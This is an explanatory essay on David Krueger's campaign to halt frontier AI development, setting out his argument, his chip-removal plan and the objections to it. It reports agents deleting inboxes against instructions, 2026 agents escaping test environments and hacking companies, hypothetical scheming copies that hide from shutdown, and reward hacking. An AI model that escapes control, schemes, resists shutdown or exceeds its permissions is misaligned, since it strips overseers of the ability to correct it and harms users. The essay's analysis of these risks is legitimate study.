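# David Krueger's case for halting the development of autonomous AI, and the case against it

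## AI agents and David Krueger's campaign

David Krueger is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal who wants governments to stop the development of more capable artificial intelligence. In *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* (March 2026), an opinion article for The Guardian, he argued that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, might escape human control, and he called for an end to their "unregulated development". Elsewhere he has asked for much more, including an indefinite international moratorium. Other people would restrict agents or slow development without stopping it. Others oppose both a halt and strict licensing, which would require developers to get permission, on stated conditions, before building or releasing a system.

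### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of numbers called parameters until it predicts the next word well. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, the model only produces text. A chatbot displays that text to a person and waits for a reply.

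A programmer turns a model into an agent by wrapping it in a much simpler program called a scaffold, which runs in a loop. The scaffold first sends the model a text containing the user's goal and a list of tools, such as tools for searching the web, running code or sending an email, with the exact wording that calls each one. The model returns some text. If that text contains a call to a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to everything that came before, and sends it all back to the model for the next step. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer with no call in it, when the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money, or when somebody stops it. The model only outputs text, so to delete an email it outputs a line amounting to "delete message 4,112", and ordinary software deletes the message.

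Suppose a woman with 5,000 old messages tells an agent to delete whatever she doesn't need. The model's first call lists the messages, and the scaffold returns senders and subject lines. The next calls open a few doubtful ones. The model then issues a call to delete 300 newsletters, receives confirmation, and moves on to another batch. There is no written rule for what she doesn't need, so the model's output determines it on every pass. If that output wrongly includes her hotel receipts, the scaffold deletes them as fast as the newsletters.

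Before the run, she can choose which tools the agent gets, since an agent without a delete tool cannot delete. During the run, the scaffold can hold each deletion until she approves it, or she can watch and shut the program down. Afterwards, she may be able to restore messages from the bin. If she types "ask me before deleting anything", the instruction is only part of the text sent to the model, which will usually follow it but doesn't have to. On a long job, the text can also grow longer than the model can take in, and her instruction may be lost when the scaffold shortens the older parts. A check in the scaffold's code avoids both problems. But approving 3,000 deletions one at a time leaves her with little reason to use an agent, so she will be tempted to loosen the check. Krueger's complaint begins with this temptation. He argues that the more control people hand to agents, the less they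 will have themselves. His example is Summer Yue, who works at Meta on alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend) and who had to run to her computer to stop an agent from deleting her inbox.

Agents became much more capable between Krueger's first campaign writings and the end of 2026. During 2025, programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began to complete software tasks that take a person hours, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). By late 2026, the strongest agents often finished work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Yudkowsky and colleagues, who campaign for a halt themselves, also say that Anthropic's Mythos model can hack at the level of a nation-state, and that agents at OpenAI got onto the internet in the spring and summer of 2026 and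 hacked other companies. Consumers have agents too. Meta has announced one named Muse, initially only for the United States, which people can use through its own app or WhatsApp, according to Sky News' *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026).

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before that summer's break-outs, judged that current systems could not take control away from people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites this judgement and lists the abilities that would have to improve: planning over long periods, concealing actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It adds that some recent incidents do resemble the rogue AI that people fear, meaning AI that acts against its operators' instructions or interests and that they cannot readily correct or stop.

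### Krueger's career

Krueger entered the field because he was worried about it. He told the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons that in 2012 he came across Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. He concluded that deep learning might, within a few decades, produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every kind of thinking. He wrote in *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, 2023) that before then he had not expected even human-level AI in his lifetime. He went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, hoping to learn that the experts had good reasons to be calm. By his account, he found that almost nobody had thought about the question and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers.

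Krueger trained in Montreal from 2013 to 2021 and interned on Google DeepMind's safety team in 2018, according to the biography printed with Krueger (2026), *Rogue AI is already here*. He then became an assistant professor at Cambridge. With Chan, Salganik and colleagues, he co-wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, an early paper on the subject of his present campaign. In a profile from his Cambridge years, the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, he was already calling advanced AI an "unprecedented global coordination challenge" in which technical research was unlikely to be decisive.

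In 2023 he initiated the one-sentence statement he is best known for in the field. *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. So did hundreds of other researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The statement proposes no remedy, which helps to explain how the heads of the leading companies could sign it alongside Krueger, who now wants to shut down their main line of work.

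Later that year Krueger joined the founding team of the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, as a research director. It was one of the first government bodies to study the risks of advanced AI. He left in early 2024, after six months. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that Krueger has since called many of the methods "silly" and "BS", and inadequate to the scale of the problem. Those remarks alone don't establish why he left, though they fit the doubts about technical work that he had voiced at Cambridge.

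He then returned to Montreal, where he is an assistant professor and a core member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Mila's page on him, *David Scott Krueger*, also lists a research chair from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. In January 2025 Krueger and several co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, on how people might lose control without a sudden takeover, through many separate decisions to hand work and power to AI. He took leave from the university for 2026 to run a nonprofit.

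### Evitable and the public statements

Krueger founded the nonprofit Evitable in 2025. Its name reflects its argument that AI "is not inevitable, it is a political choice". Evitable set out its plan for 2026 in a proposal on the funding site Manifund. It would first get its message into the press and test it with polls and focus groups, then build coalitions, and then turn the US midterm elections in November into a yes-or-no "referendum" on continued development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Krueger was funding the small organisation himself. Private donors had tentatively promised about $40,000, and his sister Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher, was volunteering.

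So the articles and interviews below are part of a planned campaign of persuasion. Evitable identified political polarisation as a risk of its work and promised strict fact-checking and no "hyperbolic rhetoric". Krueger has not always kept that promise. In Fortune, he treated three incidents in three weeks as enough to end the debate over whether rogue AI is real, and wrote that prosecuting those who build such systems should be "on the table".

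His main statements, with what each demanded:

- 7 November 2025: governments should get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them (Krueger (2025), in *AI is not inevitable*, the post that launched Evitable).
- January 2026: an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, since other measures would not bring the risk down to an acceptable level (Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an answer to a survey about resilience).
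- 6 March 2026: enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and development, with rules on use as a lesser measure (the Guardian article).
- 27 March 2026: a "global shutdown of advanced AI development" through control or elimination of the chips (the Fortune article).
- 2 April 2026: an end to the industry that supplies AI's compute, the computing power for training and running models (Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*).
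- 29 April 2026: a government response to what he called an "acute crisis", at a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in the US Capitol. Building superintelligence, he said there, was like "summoning an alien species", in a remark that the magazine Responsible Statecraft reported.
- 6 August 2026: regulation and moratoriums to halt the growth of AI's computing power and complexity (Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026), an interview).
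- 14 September 2026: an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development" (Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*).

The September demand was a reply to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had just published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed the idea. Krueger told Vennavally-Rao that such calls were "very, very welcome" but that the plans did not go far or fast enough.

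Krueger's demands changed little over these ten months, and chips already appear in the first entry. He does vary how much of the programme he presents to each audience. The Guardian article does not mention chips, and someone who had read nothing else by him could take him for an advocate of tough rules. In his Canadian testimony, given by June 2026, he asked for action to "slow or pause" development internationally, a milder phrase than "shutdown", but he also told the committee that removing the chips and their factories would be one simple way to do it.

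### Regulating development or stopping it

Ending unregulated development could mean regulating it or stopping it, and Krueger argues for both in the Guardian article. He would have developers give each system a clear and limited purpose and produce evidence that it is fit for that purpose. Companies could also report overall usage figures, which would show whether customers were widely using a product for other purposes. But he prefers an enforced halt to building more capable AI, and writes that the "safest, sanest option" is to stop racing to make AI smarter.

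His reason for that order is how agents work. The scaffold is simple software, and anyone can copy a free version. Many powerful models, including those Krueger mentions from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them. A government might forbid a bank to let an agent move its customers' money, but it can hardly stop millions of people from setting up their own agents. Krueger would therefore limit how capable the underlying model can become, because a new frontier model, unlike a scaffold, requires huge investment and a great many specialised chips. The reasoning is sound, but a halt would leave existing models available, and agents running on them could still delete people's inboxes, so rules on use would still be needed.

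In a later post, *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, Krueger calls stopping "a particular form of regulating AI" and says other forms "also have their place". Once a treaty had ended the race, he argues, each country could regulate according to its own values without fear of falling behind its rivals. By "easier" he means that stopping is an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He sets aside the politics of getting governments to agree, which many people would consider the hardest part. He allows that perhaps no international regulation could slow AI appreciably. He also allows that a subtler scheme might work as well as stopping and keep more of the benefits, but his "money" is on stopping as the only approach that would be enough.

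The same post shows how regulation can turn into a halt. A government that requires safety tests presumably means to block systems that fail them, so if no developer can pass, nobody may build. One commenter reminded Krueger that he had co-written an influential paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The commenter argued that because it is uncertain how to test AI, developers should have to produce independently reviewed safety cases of a high standard, and development should continue on those terms. Krueger writes in the post that he believes alignment is "not doomed", so the commenter overstated his position by attributing the disagreement to a belief that there would never be a path to safe AI. Krueger doubts that anyone will be able, in the foreseeable future, to demonstrate a system's safety well enough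 for a rival government to rely on the demonstration.

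## Krueger's argument that autonomous agents endanger humanity

Krueger gives his reasons for a halt in pieces, across newspaper articles, interviews, blog posts and two academic papers that he co-wrote. In its strongest form, the argument has seven premises:

1. People give agents more and more control, because agents are useful. (Empirical, plus a prediction that the trend will continue.)
2. Developers "grow" models through training and do not program them, so nobody can fix a model's goals exactly. (Empirical, for present methods.)
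3. Agents will become able to survive and copy themselves without human help. (Prediction.)
4. Agents that seem safe alone may behave differently among other agents. (Empirical.)
5. Competition punishes whoever keeps humans in the loop, that is, whoever has people make or approve the decisions. (Empirical in some trades today, a prediction for whole societies.)
6. Within a few years AI will surpass people at every kind of thinking, and robots will soon follow in physical work. (Prediction.)
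7. Nobody should gamble with humanity's survival for benefits that people could have later at less risk. (Value judgement.)

Krueger infers from the claims about AI that, on the present course, people will probably lose control of their future and quite likely die out. From this forecast and the value judgement, he concludes that the development of autonomous AI should be halted.

The argument describes two ways people could lose control to AI, so refuting one does not defeat it. A sudden loss of control would require models with goals that nobody chose and the means to survive on their own. But people could also lose power gradually to perfectly obedient systems, through competition alone. Both scenarios require AI to become far more capable than it is now. Agents already act against instructions, for example by deleting somebody's inbox, but this doesn't threaten anyone's life.

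### How well the premises hold

Krueger's premise that people hand over control to AI is the easiest to confirm. In *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity*, he points out that Goldman Sachs has embraced agents and that consumers use AI even when they don't trust it. He adds that Anthropic admitted to using its newest model extensively, "under time pressure", to write the code for that model's own safety tests.

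He had worked on this premise three years earlier. In their 2023 paper, Chan and colleagues declined to draw a sharp line between agents and other software. Instead they named four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the operator sets a goal without spelling out how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: the system's actions affect the world with no person in between.
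- Goal-directedness: the system acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review to illustrate agency. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and returns the finished review, so the researcher no longer chooses which papers matter, and perhaps cannot. A factory robot may run for a long time without an operator, but it affects only the product it is making, so they call it autonomous but deny that it has agency. Their account does not require machines to be conscious, and they insist that calling software an agent takes no responsibility away from the people who build it.

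Chan and colleagues expected agency to grow because companies would save on labour, armies would fear being slower than their enemies, and researchers wanted the prestige. A system free to choose its own method may also find a better one than its designers would have, as when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of an apparently baffling move. They thought hype and investment would outweigh the frequent failures of deployed AI, which ought to put buyers off. They expressly did not claim that much more agentic systems were coming soon, which proved too cautious.

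The premise that models are grown is also true, but it isn't enough to support the argument. Krueger compares training to trial and error, and the resulting model has no line of code specifying a goal that an engineer could correct. The score used in training can also be a poor measure of what the developers wanted. Chan and colleagues cite a program that was trained to get points in a boat-racing video game and drove in circles collecting them, never finishing the race. Even with the right score, a system may behave quite differently in conditions unlike those it was trained in. But companies survive without being able to set their employees' goals exactly. The argument needs the stronger claim that small errors in a system's goals become dangerous once the system is more capable than the people supervising it. That claim is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the way developers make models.

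Survival without human help covers two abilities. The first is copying, since a program that can get into other computers might install itself there. After an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment in 2026, Krueger demanded that the company demonstrate that no copy was running on somebody else's machine, though he did not claim to know of one. The second is operating without people altogether. Krueger distinguishes the two in the Guardian article when he warns against waiting until AI is "not only autonomous, but self-sufficient". A copy on a stolen server still depends on people to run the power station and replace broken parts, so escaped agents could be a serious nuisance for years before they became self-sufficient in his sense.

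For its claim about groups of agents, *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* relies on Moltbook, a website where agents post messages to one another. Some agents discussed their dependence on humans and the prospect of being shut down, and one front-page post proposed a "total purge" of humanity. Krueger acknowledges that this post was probably somebody's joke and that people have impersonated agents on the site, so Moltbook is weak evidence of what agents do by themselves. His stronger argument is that new ideas and fashions keep arising wherever agents meet, and no laboratory can reproduce them in advance. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has also urged governments to respond quickly to the risks of interacting agents. The difficulty of testing is a reason to distrust a test that finds no problems, but not a reason to expect groups of agents to turn on people.

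### A sudden loss of control

Krueger's faster route begins with a superintelligence going rogue, either in a single copy or in every copy at once. In his blog post *AI might surprise itself by going rogue*, he gives three ways all the copies might go rogue together. They might have been scheming, or secretly planning against their overseers while appearing to cooperate. Or a copy might think for longer in use than it ever did in testing and conclude that obeying people is not the best way to realise its values, much as an overworked parent with a few free weeks may decide to quit their job and leave their marriage. It could then pass the conclusion to the others. Or a world event might put every copy in a situation none had met before.

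If a model's values changed through long reflection or new experience, it would have had no secret plan beforehand for an inspector to find. Krueger supports these possibilities by analogy with people, and also mentions the chemistry teacher who becomes a drug dealer in *Breaking Bad*. He cites no model whose values have changed in this way. A developer should rule out these possibilities, but Krueger doesn't estimate how likely they are.

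Krueger admits that his account of what would follow is even vaguer. He told Democracy Now! that such a system might invent new biological weapons and could plan ten steps further ahead than the smartest human strategists. It might also kill people without attacking them. In his interviews with Mattila, he imagined AI building so much computing infrastructure that the waste heat would boil the oceans.

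The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the emphasis on rogue systems is a mistake. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would give, and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create. He writes that people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk as a result. If he is right, models that faithfully obey their users would not be enough to keep anyone safe, because some users want to do terrible things.

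In *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of his years of arguing with other researchers, Krueger writes that he was "never quite convinced" that superintelligent systems would necessarily want to take over, but he saw plenty of reasons why reckless or negligent people might build ones that did. He told Mattila that the source of these problems is more likely to be social than technical.

### Gradual disempowerment

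*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, describes the social version of the danger. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to do the work, pay the taxes, fight the wars and pass on the ideas. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. If AI comes to do all these jobs better and more cheaply, the dependence ends. Deliberate steering weakens too, since a strike doesn't threaten a company that can immediately replace the strikers.

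In the economy, the mechanism is the loss of wages. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and the share of output paid to labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. A woman can buy coffee mainly because somebody pays her to work. Earlier machines still left her work to do. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person had to know which sums were worth doing. An AI that can do both leaves her without paid work, and businesses then have less and less reason to make what she wants.

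The argument about states is similar. A government funded by taxes on AI companies needs an educated or contented population less. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and answers less to its citizens because it needs less from them. Police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can do, and automated forces would remove that limit. In culture, an ideology that ruined its believers used to disappear along with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas, even an ideology that is deadly to people might last.

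Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even grow richer, while AI makes a growing share of decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford what they need to live. People could die out this way without any AI system having tried to kill them. Every system might have done what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues consider aligning individual systems insufficient.

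The state could redistribute the wealth, but citizens would then depend on the government for income, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. The state would gain power over citizens just as its reasons to listen to them were weakening. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, including taxes on AI revenue and new ways of measuring human influence, but they write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

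The comparison with rentier states is better evidence that people would lose influence over their governments than of how much they would lose. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, so institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Governments also look after pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Neither case is conclusive, because Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country and pensioners have working children who vote. But both suggest that the loss would be slower and less certain than the paper implies, which would leave people some time to resist.

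*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people steadily lose power. The assumption needs defending, because a society whose institutions were failing might also fail to keep its power stations and chip factories running, and the process would stall. The natural reply is that AI would be running them by then. If so, the gradual route depends on machines that can do physical work as well as office work.

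### "Adopt or die"

Krueger calls the force behind both routes "adopt or die". As AI gets better at running companies, he told Mattila, every decision a person makes will put the business at a disadvantage, and shareholders might sue a company for using human judgement at all. Workers who refuse to automate their jobs may become unemployable. The winners end up with more money, but they gain less than they seem to because they got ahead by letting AI decide, and their AI also determines how to spend the money.

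In the 2023 paper, Chan and colleagues likewise described power diffusing away from humans as separate groups each delegated a little more. They also described the opposite danger, that a small "coding elite" of developers, executives and investors would accumulate the power. Krueger told Mattila that such an elite would probably rule only temporarily, since its members would face the same pressure to delegate their decisions.

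In *The real AI deploys itself*, Krueger argues that an AI as capable as the best people could overcome the obstacles that many people expect to slow its adoption, such as businesses needing time to learn how to use it, distrustful managers and regulation. It could do this by working as a consultant, salesperson and lobbyist. He suggests that an AI company might offer a free month of AI labour, or break the law until customers depended on its product, as Uber did. He adds that copies of an AI could share whatever each one learned, and that transistors are more than a million times faster than neurons. The speed comparison is misleading, because a model performs an enormous number of operations to produce each word. Krueger's argument also covers only "real AI", which he defines as at least equal to top human scientists. He accepts that these obstacles matter for less capable AI, so his argument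 gives little idea of how fast change will come before real AI exists.

The comparison with business is also limited. Keeping people in charge puts a company at a disadvantage only if its rivals are free not to do so, and a law that bound them all would remove that disadvantage. Krueger objects, as he does to other rules on use, that people can run the software at home, and he told Mattila that policing this would take unprecedented surveillance. This objection is much weaker for banks and listed companies, which already keep records and submit to inspection. Competitive pressure between countries is harder to remove, and Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger point here. If some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

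### Robots that build robots

When Mattila said that he could imagine danger from robots making robots, Krueger answered that this was exactly what to imagine. At present, mining, manufacturing and transport depend on human labour. In Krueger's scenario, robots mine and refine the ore, then design and build the next robot, while AI runs the business side and keeps the operation profitable, all without human involvement at any step. If people did not intervene, he said, the robots could convert every resource they could reach into more robots.

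The number of robots could grow quickly because each new robot could immediately help build more, whereas a human worker takes about twenty years to raise. Krueger gives no rate of growth, but if the number doubled every year, a thousand robots would become about a million in ten years and a billion in twenty.

Krueger suggests that the loop might run through five or fifty companies, each buying from the others, so that nobody noticed it had closed. Kulveit and colleagues discuss a similar idea, Critch and Russell's "production web", in which automated companies come to prefer dealing with each other until none of them depends on human workers or customers. Krueger told Democracy Now! that armed robots might guard the factories. He admitted that the whole picture sounds far-fetched, but called it just a series of steps in removing people from the process, with "no natural endpoint".

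No single step toward a robot economy that runs without people looks impossible, but completing them all would be very hard. Robots need advanced chips, and Krueger himself, in arguing for a halt, describes the supply chain for those chips as extremely concentrated and among the most advanced technology in the world. A robot economy would have to reproduce that whole chain without human help before it could do without people. Until then, people would still have control over it at many points.

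### Why not pull the plug?

The most common objection is that people could switch a dangerous AI off. Krueger agrees that they could switch off today's agents. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, he writes that agents already go rogue but are not yet clever enough, or don't have the bodies, to stop anyone from unplugging the computer.

For later systems, Krueger's first reply is that the AI may have escaped to computers elsewhere. The same post describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The participants included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI in the game conspicuously went rogue, and the players took a few months to shut it down internationally by unplugging all the servers. By then, a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers, and most of the players agreed that it would probably find a way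 to outmanoeuvre everyone. Krueger later wrote in a comment that stopping a rogue AI once it is loose requires finding or containing every copy.

This kind of exercise mostly reveals what its players already believe. It does show that a shutdown is hard because it takes time to organise, while software copies itself quickly. But the players had unplugged all the AIs that might have fought the rogue one, and Krueger concedes in his post that the outcome seems to depend critically on what opposes a rogue AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that if people solved alignment, their AIs could compete for control just as hard as rogue ones, so the larger side would tend to win. Krueger dislikes this because people would have to keep handing power to AI to defend themselves from it. That is an understandable objection, but it doesn't show that the defence would fail.

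His other reply, which he gave to Mattila, does not assume that AI is superhumanly cunning. People could stop burning fossil fuels tomorrow, but they don't, because the fuels are valuable and stopping would take coordinated action. AI may become just as hard to give up. This is the better answer because it explains why people who could switch AI off might not do so, even as they slowly lost influence. It is less convincing about a sudden attack, because people would have a much stronger reason to act together against machines that had begun to kill them than against a slow rise in temperature.

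### Why would AI reach a remote village?

Mattila also asked how AI could be in charge of an African village that has never had basic infrastructure. He said that about a billion people live in extreme poverty, and that corruption or deliberate isolation, as in North Korea, keeps technology out very effectively. Krueger answered that human labour is the bottleneck and that automation would remove that bottleneck. He said rich countries leave poor ones alone partly out of respect for sovereignty and partly because rich countries are busy and not very competently run. He added that anyone who did without AI would become weak and an easy target for those who used it.

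This shows that AI could reach the village, but not why anyone, or any AI, would bother to. Krueger's remark about the oceans is a stronger answer. If the growth of computing made the planet too hot to live on, the villagers would die even if AI never reached them, so their isolation protects them only if the harm has to spread through people adopting AI.

### Why would conflicting goals lead to extermination?

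Krueger's oldest explanation of why an AI whose goals conflicted with people's might kill them, rather than ignore them or bargain with them, dates from his student days in Montreal. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, he said that it would "eat the earth". He recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* explaining that it would probably have grand ambitions, want to colonise the reachable universe as fast as possible, and turn the matter of the Earth, people included, into something more useful to it. On this view, people would die because they were in the way, as animals do when a developer clears a forest.

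The argument relies partly on the claim that some things help with almost any goal. Chan and colleagues give money as an example, and cite an experiment in which further training made a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or avoid being switched off. They warned that expressing such a wish is different from acting on it. An AI's demand for resources would lead to extinction only if it kept growing until too little was left for people to live on. Competition could keep demand growing, because AIs or AI-run companies that stopped expanding would lose ground to those that carried on. Kulveit and colleagues add that people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish.

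Krueger also considers bad outcomes short of extinction. He told Mattila that people might survive in much smaller numbers, or live as pets or farm animals do now. His premises support some such loss of power much better than they support the death of everyone. The difference may not matter for his purposes, since few people would accept living like farm animals, but it does matter when he puts a probability on extinction.

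### Krueger's probabilities and dates

Krueger (2026) wrote in January that AI was set to surpass human intelligence across the board in "roughly five years", and that extinction "could be more likely than not". In his interviews with Mattila in April and June, he said that extinction is more likely than not on the current trajectory. He then expected superhuman AI probably within four years, and superhuman robotics within another four. These estimates put superhuman AI at about 2030 or 2031 and superhuman robotics at about 2034. In August he told Democracy Now! that the AI companies expect slightly faster progress than he does. They spoke of removing people from AI research that year, while he thought it might take a couple of years.

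These are Krueger's personal judgements. He doesn't derive the probability from the premises or divide it between the sudden and gradual routes. Other people who share his worry have given quite different numbers. *The Problem*, a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years and, in April 2024, as putting the existential threat at more than 50 percent. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, puts the chance of extinction by the gradual route alone at 50 percent, most of it from AI that takes control during the 2030s.

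Krueger's figure also applies only if nobody changes course, and he told Mattila that even then there was "a good chance" of things turning out okay or even great. Someone could accept all his premises and still put the risk of extinction at 10 percent, by expecting people to notice the danger and react in time. But that person might still want a halt. If it is wrong to gamble with everyone's survival for benefits that could wait, it is wrong even at 10 percent, and Krueger's estimate could be several times too high without changing what he asks governments to do.

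## Krueger's plan to stop frontier AI by removing the chips

### From rules on agents to limits on models

Krueger's main remedy for dangerous agents is to take away computer chips, since anyone can turn a downloaded model into an agent but few can train a frontier model. He told Mattila in interviews that an openly available version of any new system tends to appear within about a year, and that from then on a government could enforce rules on agents only by watching what people do on their own computers. Krueger rejects surveillance on that scale, so he wants governments to control the chips or get rid of them before anyone trains a more capable model.

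The claim about people's own computers is too strong, because the largest open-weight models need several data-centre chips, which together have far more computing power than a laptop. But people can rent those chips by the hour, so a rule on agents would still depend on someone checking what renters do with them.

A bigger gap in the argument is that a law can be useful without catching every offender, depending on how much harm one offender could do. If people are losing power gradually, as companies and governments hand decisions to AI, a few thousand hobbyists with illegal agents hardly matter, and inspectors can visit the companies. But one offender may be enough to cause disaster if the danger is an agent that can design a pathogen or copy itself across the internet. The case for removing chips as well as banning agents is therefore much stronger for a sudden loss of control than for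 a gradual one, even though Krueger thinks the underlying problem is more likely to be social.

It also matters that governments act before training, not just before release. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must police much more intrusively, because they have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

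### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips used for frontier AI but has no factory to make them. It sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose fabrication plants, or fabs, make nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. Krueger thinks Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and that China's best manufacturer, SMIC, is further behind.

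A fab prints circuits onto discs of silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print with it. Each machine costs about $200 million, according to *building the pause button*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. The German company Zeiss makes the machines' mirrors, which Krueger calls lenses. Glass lenses wouldn't work because they absorb EUV light. Mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina are another bottleneck, because they supply very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. Krueger mistakenly says that most of the silicon itself comes from these mines.

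The finished chips go to data centres. Companies train a frontier model by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which they pack close together because the chips constantly exchange results. A building full of them uses so much electricity and needs so much cooling that it is hard to hide.

Because the supply chain is so concentrated, a few friendly governments could stop the production of new chips. All the main links are in the United States or allied places, and a break at any one of them stops everything after it. Nobody could quickly build a replacement. Krueger argues that TSMC as a whole knows how to make its chips but no single employee does, and that this is why determined Chinese espionage has failed to copy the process. The Dutch government already requires a permit to export EUV machines. PauseAI adds that the machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades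 Taiwan, so in some ways "the Pause button is already built".

That button would stop only new chips. The ones already installed, including those in China, would keep working for years, and governments would have to deal with them where they are. Useful AI hardware also doesn't always require EUV. TSMC used an older kind of machine to make Nvidia's A100, the 2020 chip that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, and SMIC has used similar machines to make AI chips for Huawei. A ban on EUV alone would therefore set hardware back roughly to 2020, when it was already good enough to start the present boom. Krueger accepts that governments might have to include older technology, and that this gets harder the further back they go.

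### Closing the factories and collecting the chips

Krueger published his plan in April 2026 and repeated the main points to Mattila. The plan would begin with an international agreement that let each country check on the others. He thinks a deal between the United States and China might be enough to get other countries to join. He sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is the furthest ahead and is racing hardest.

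Governments would then close the fabs that make advanced chips and shut down much of their suppliers' work. They would also take existing chips out of use and get rid of the giant data centres that hold them.

The owners would receive compensation. Governments could buy out the companies and buy back stray chips from anyone who handed them in, perhaps at well above the market price. The premium makes sense because each chip destroyed would make the remaining ones more valuable to a secret developer, so governments would have to keep raising their offers. The plan includes no estimate of the total cost. Krueger (2026), *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, describes AI development as a "multi-trillion-dollar investment", so a full buyout would be among the largest purchases any government has ever made.

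Finally, governments might have to monitor people who had worked in the industry, in case they started again elsewhere. Krueger says this would not come close to mass surveillance. He is right about the scale, since even TSMC's workforce of more than 80,000 is tiny compared with the number of people who own a computer. But the people being monitored would have committed no offence, and an indefinite halt would require monitoring them indefinitely.

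Krueger stresses that delay weakens the plan. Each year there are more chips to find and more companies able to make them. Any search will miss some, and as open-weight models and training methods improve, the chips it misses become more dangerous.

### Prosecuting developers for endangerment

Another of Krueger's suggestions would need no treaty. In Fortune in March, he argued that creating AI that could go rogue and kill people "constitutes endangerment", which is already a crime. He would consider prosecuting anyone who builds such a system or encourages one to go rogue, and he rejects the excuse that everyone else is doing it.

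American endangerment law varies by state, but a prosecutor must typically prove that the accused consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death or serious injury. Some developers have made awareness of the risk easier to prove. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. But that forecast is about the whole technology, and a jury would have to decide beyond reasonable doubt that one company's model had put people in danger, while expert witnesses disagreed about whether it could. The case would be far easier to prove after somebody had died, but that would be too late for Krueger's purpose. The threat of prosecution might still make executives more careful, but existing law is a poor substitute for a rule that sets out in advance what developers may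 not build.

### What people would keep

Krueger says the main thing consumers would lose is AI, and that they would keep their phones and laptops, which he thinks haven't improved much recently. He is willing to undo about ten years of progress in AI hardware.

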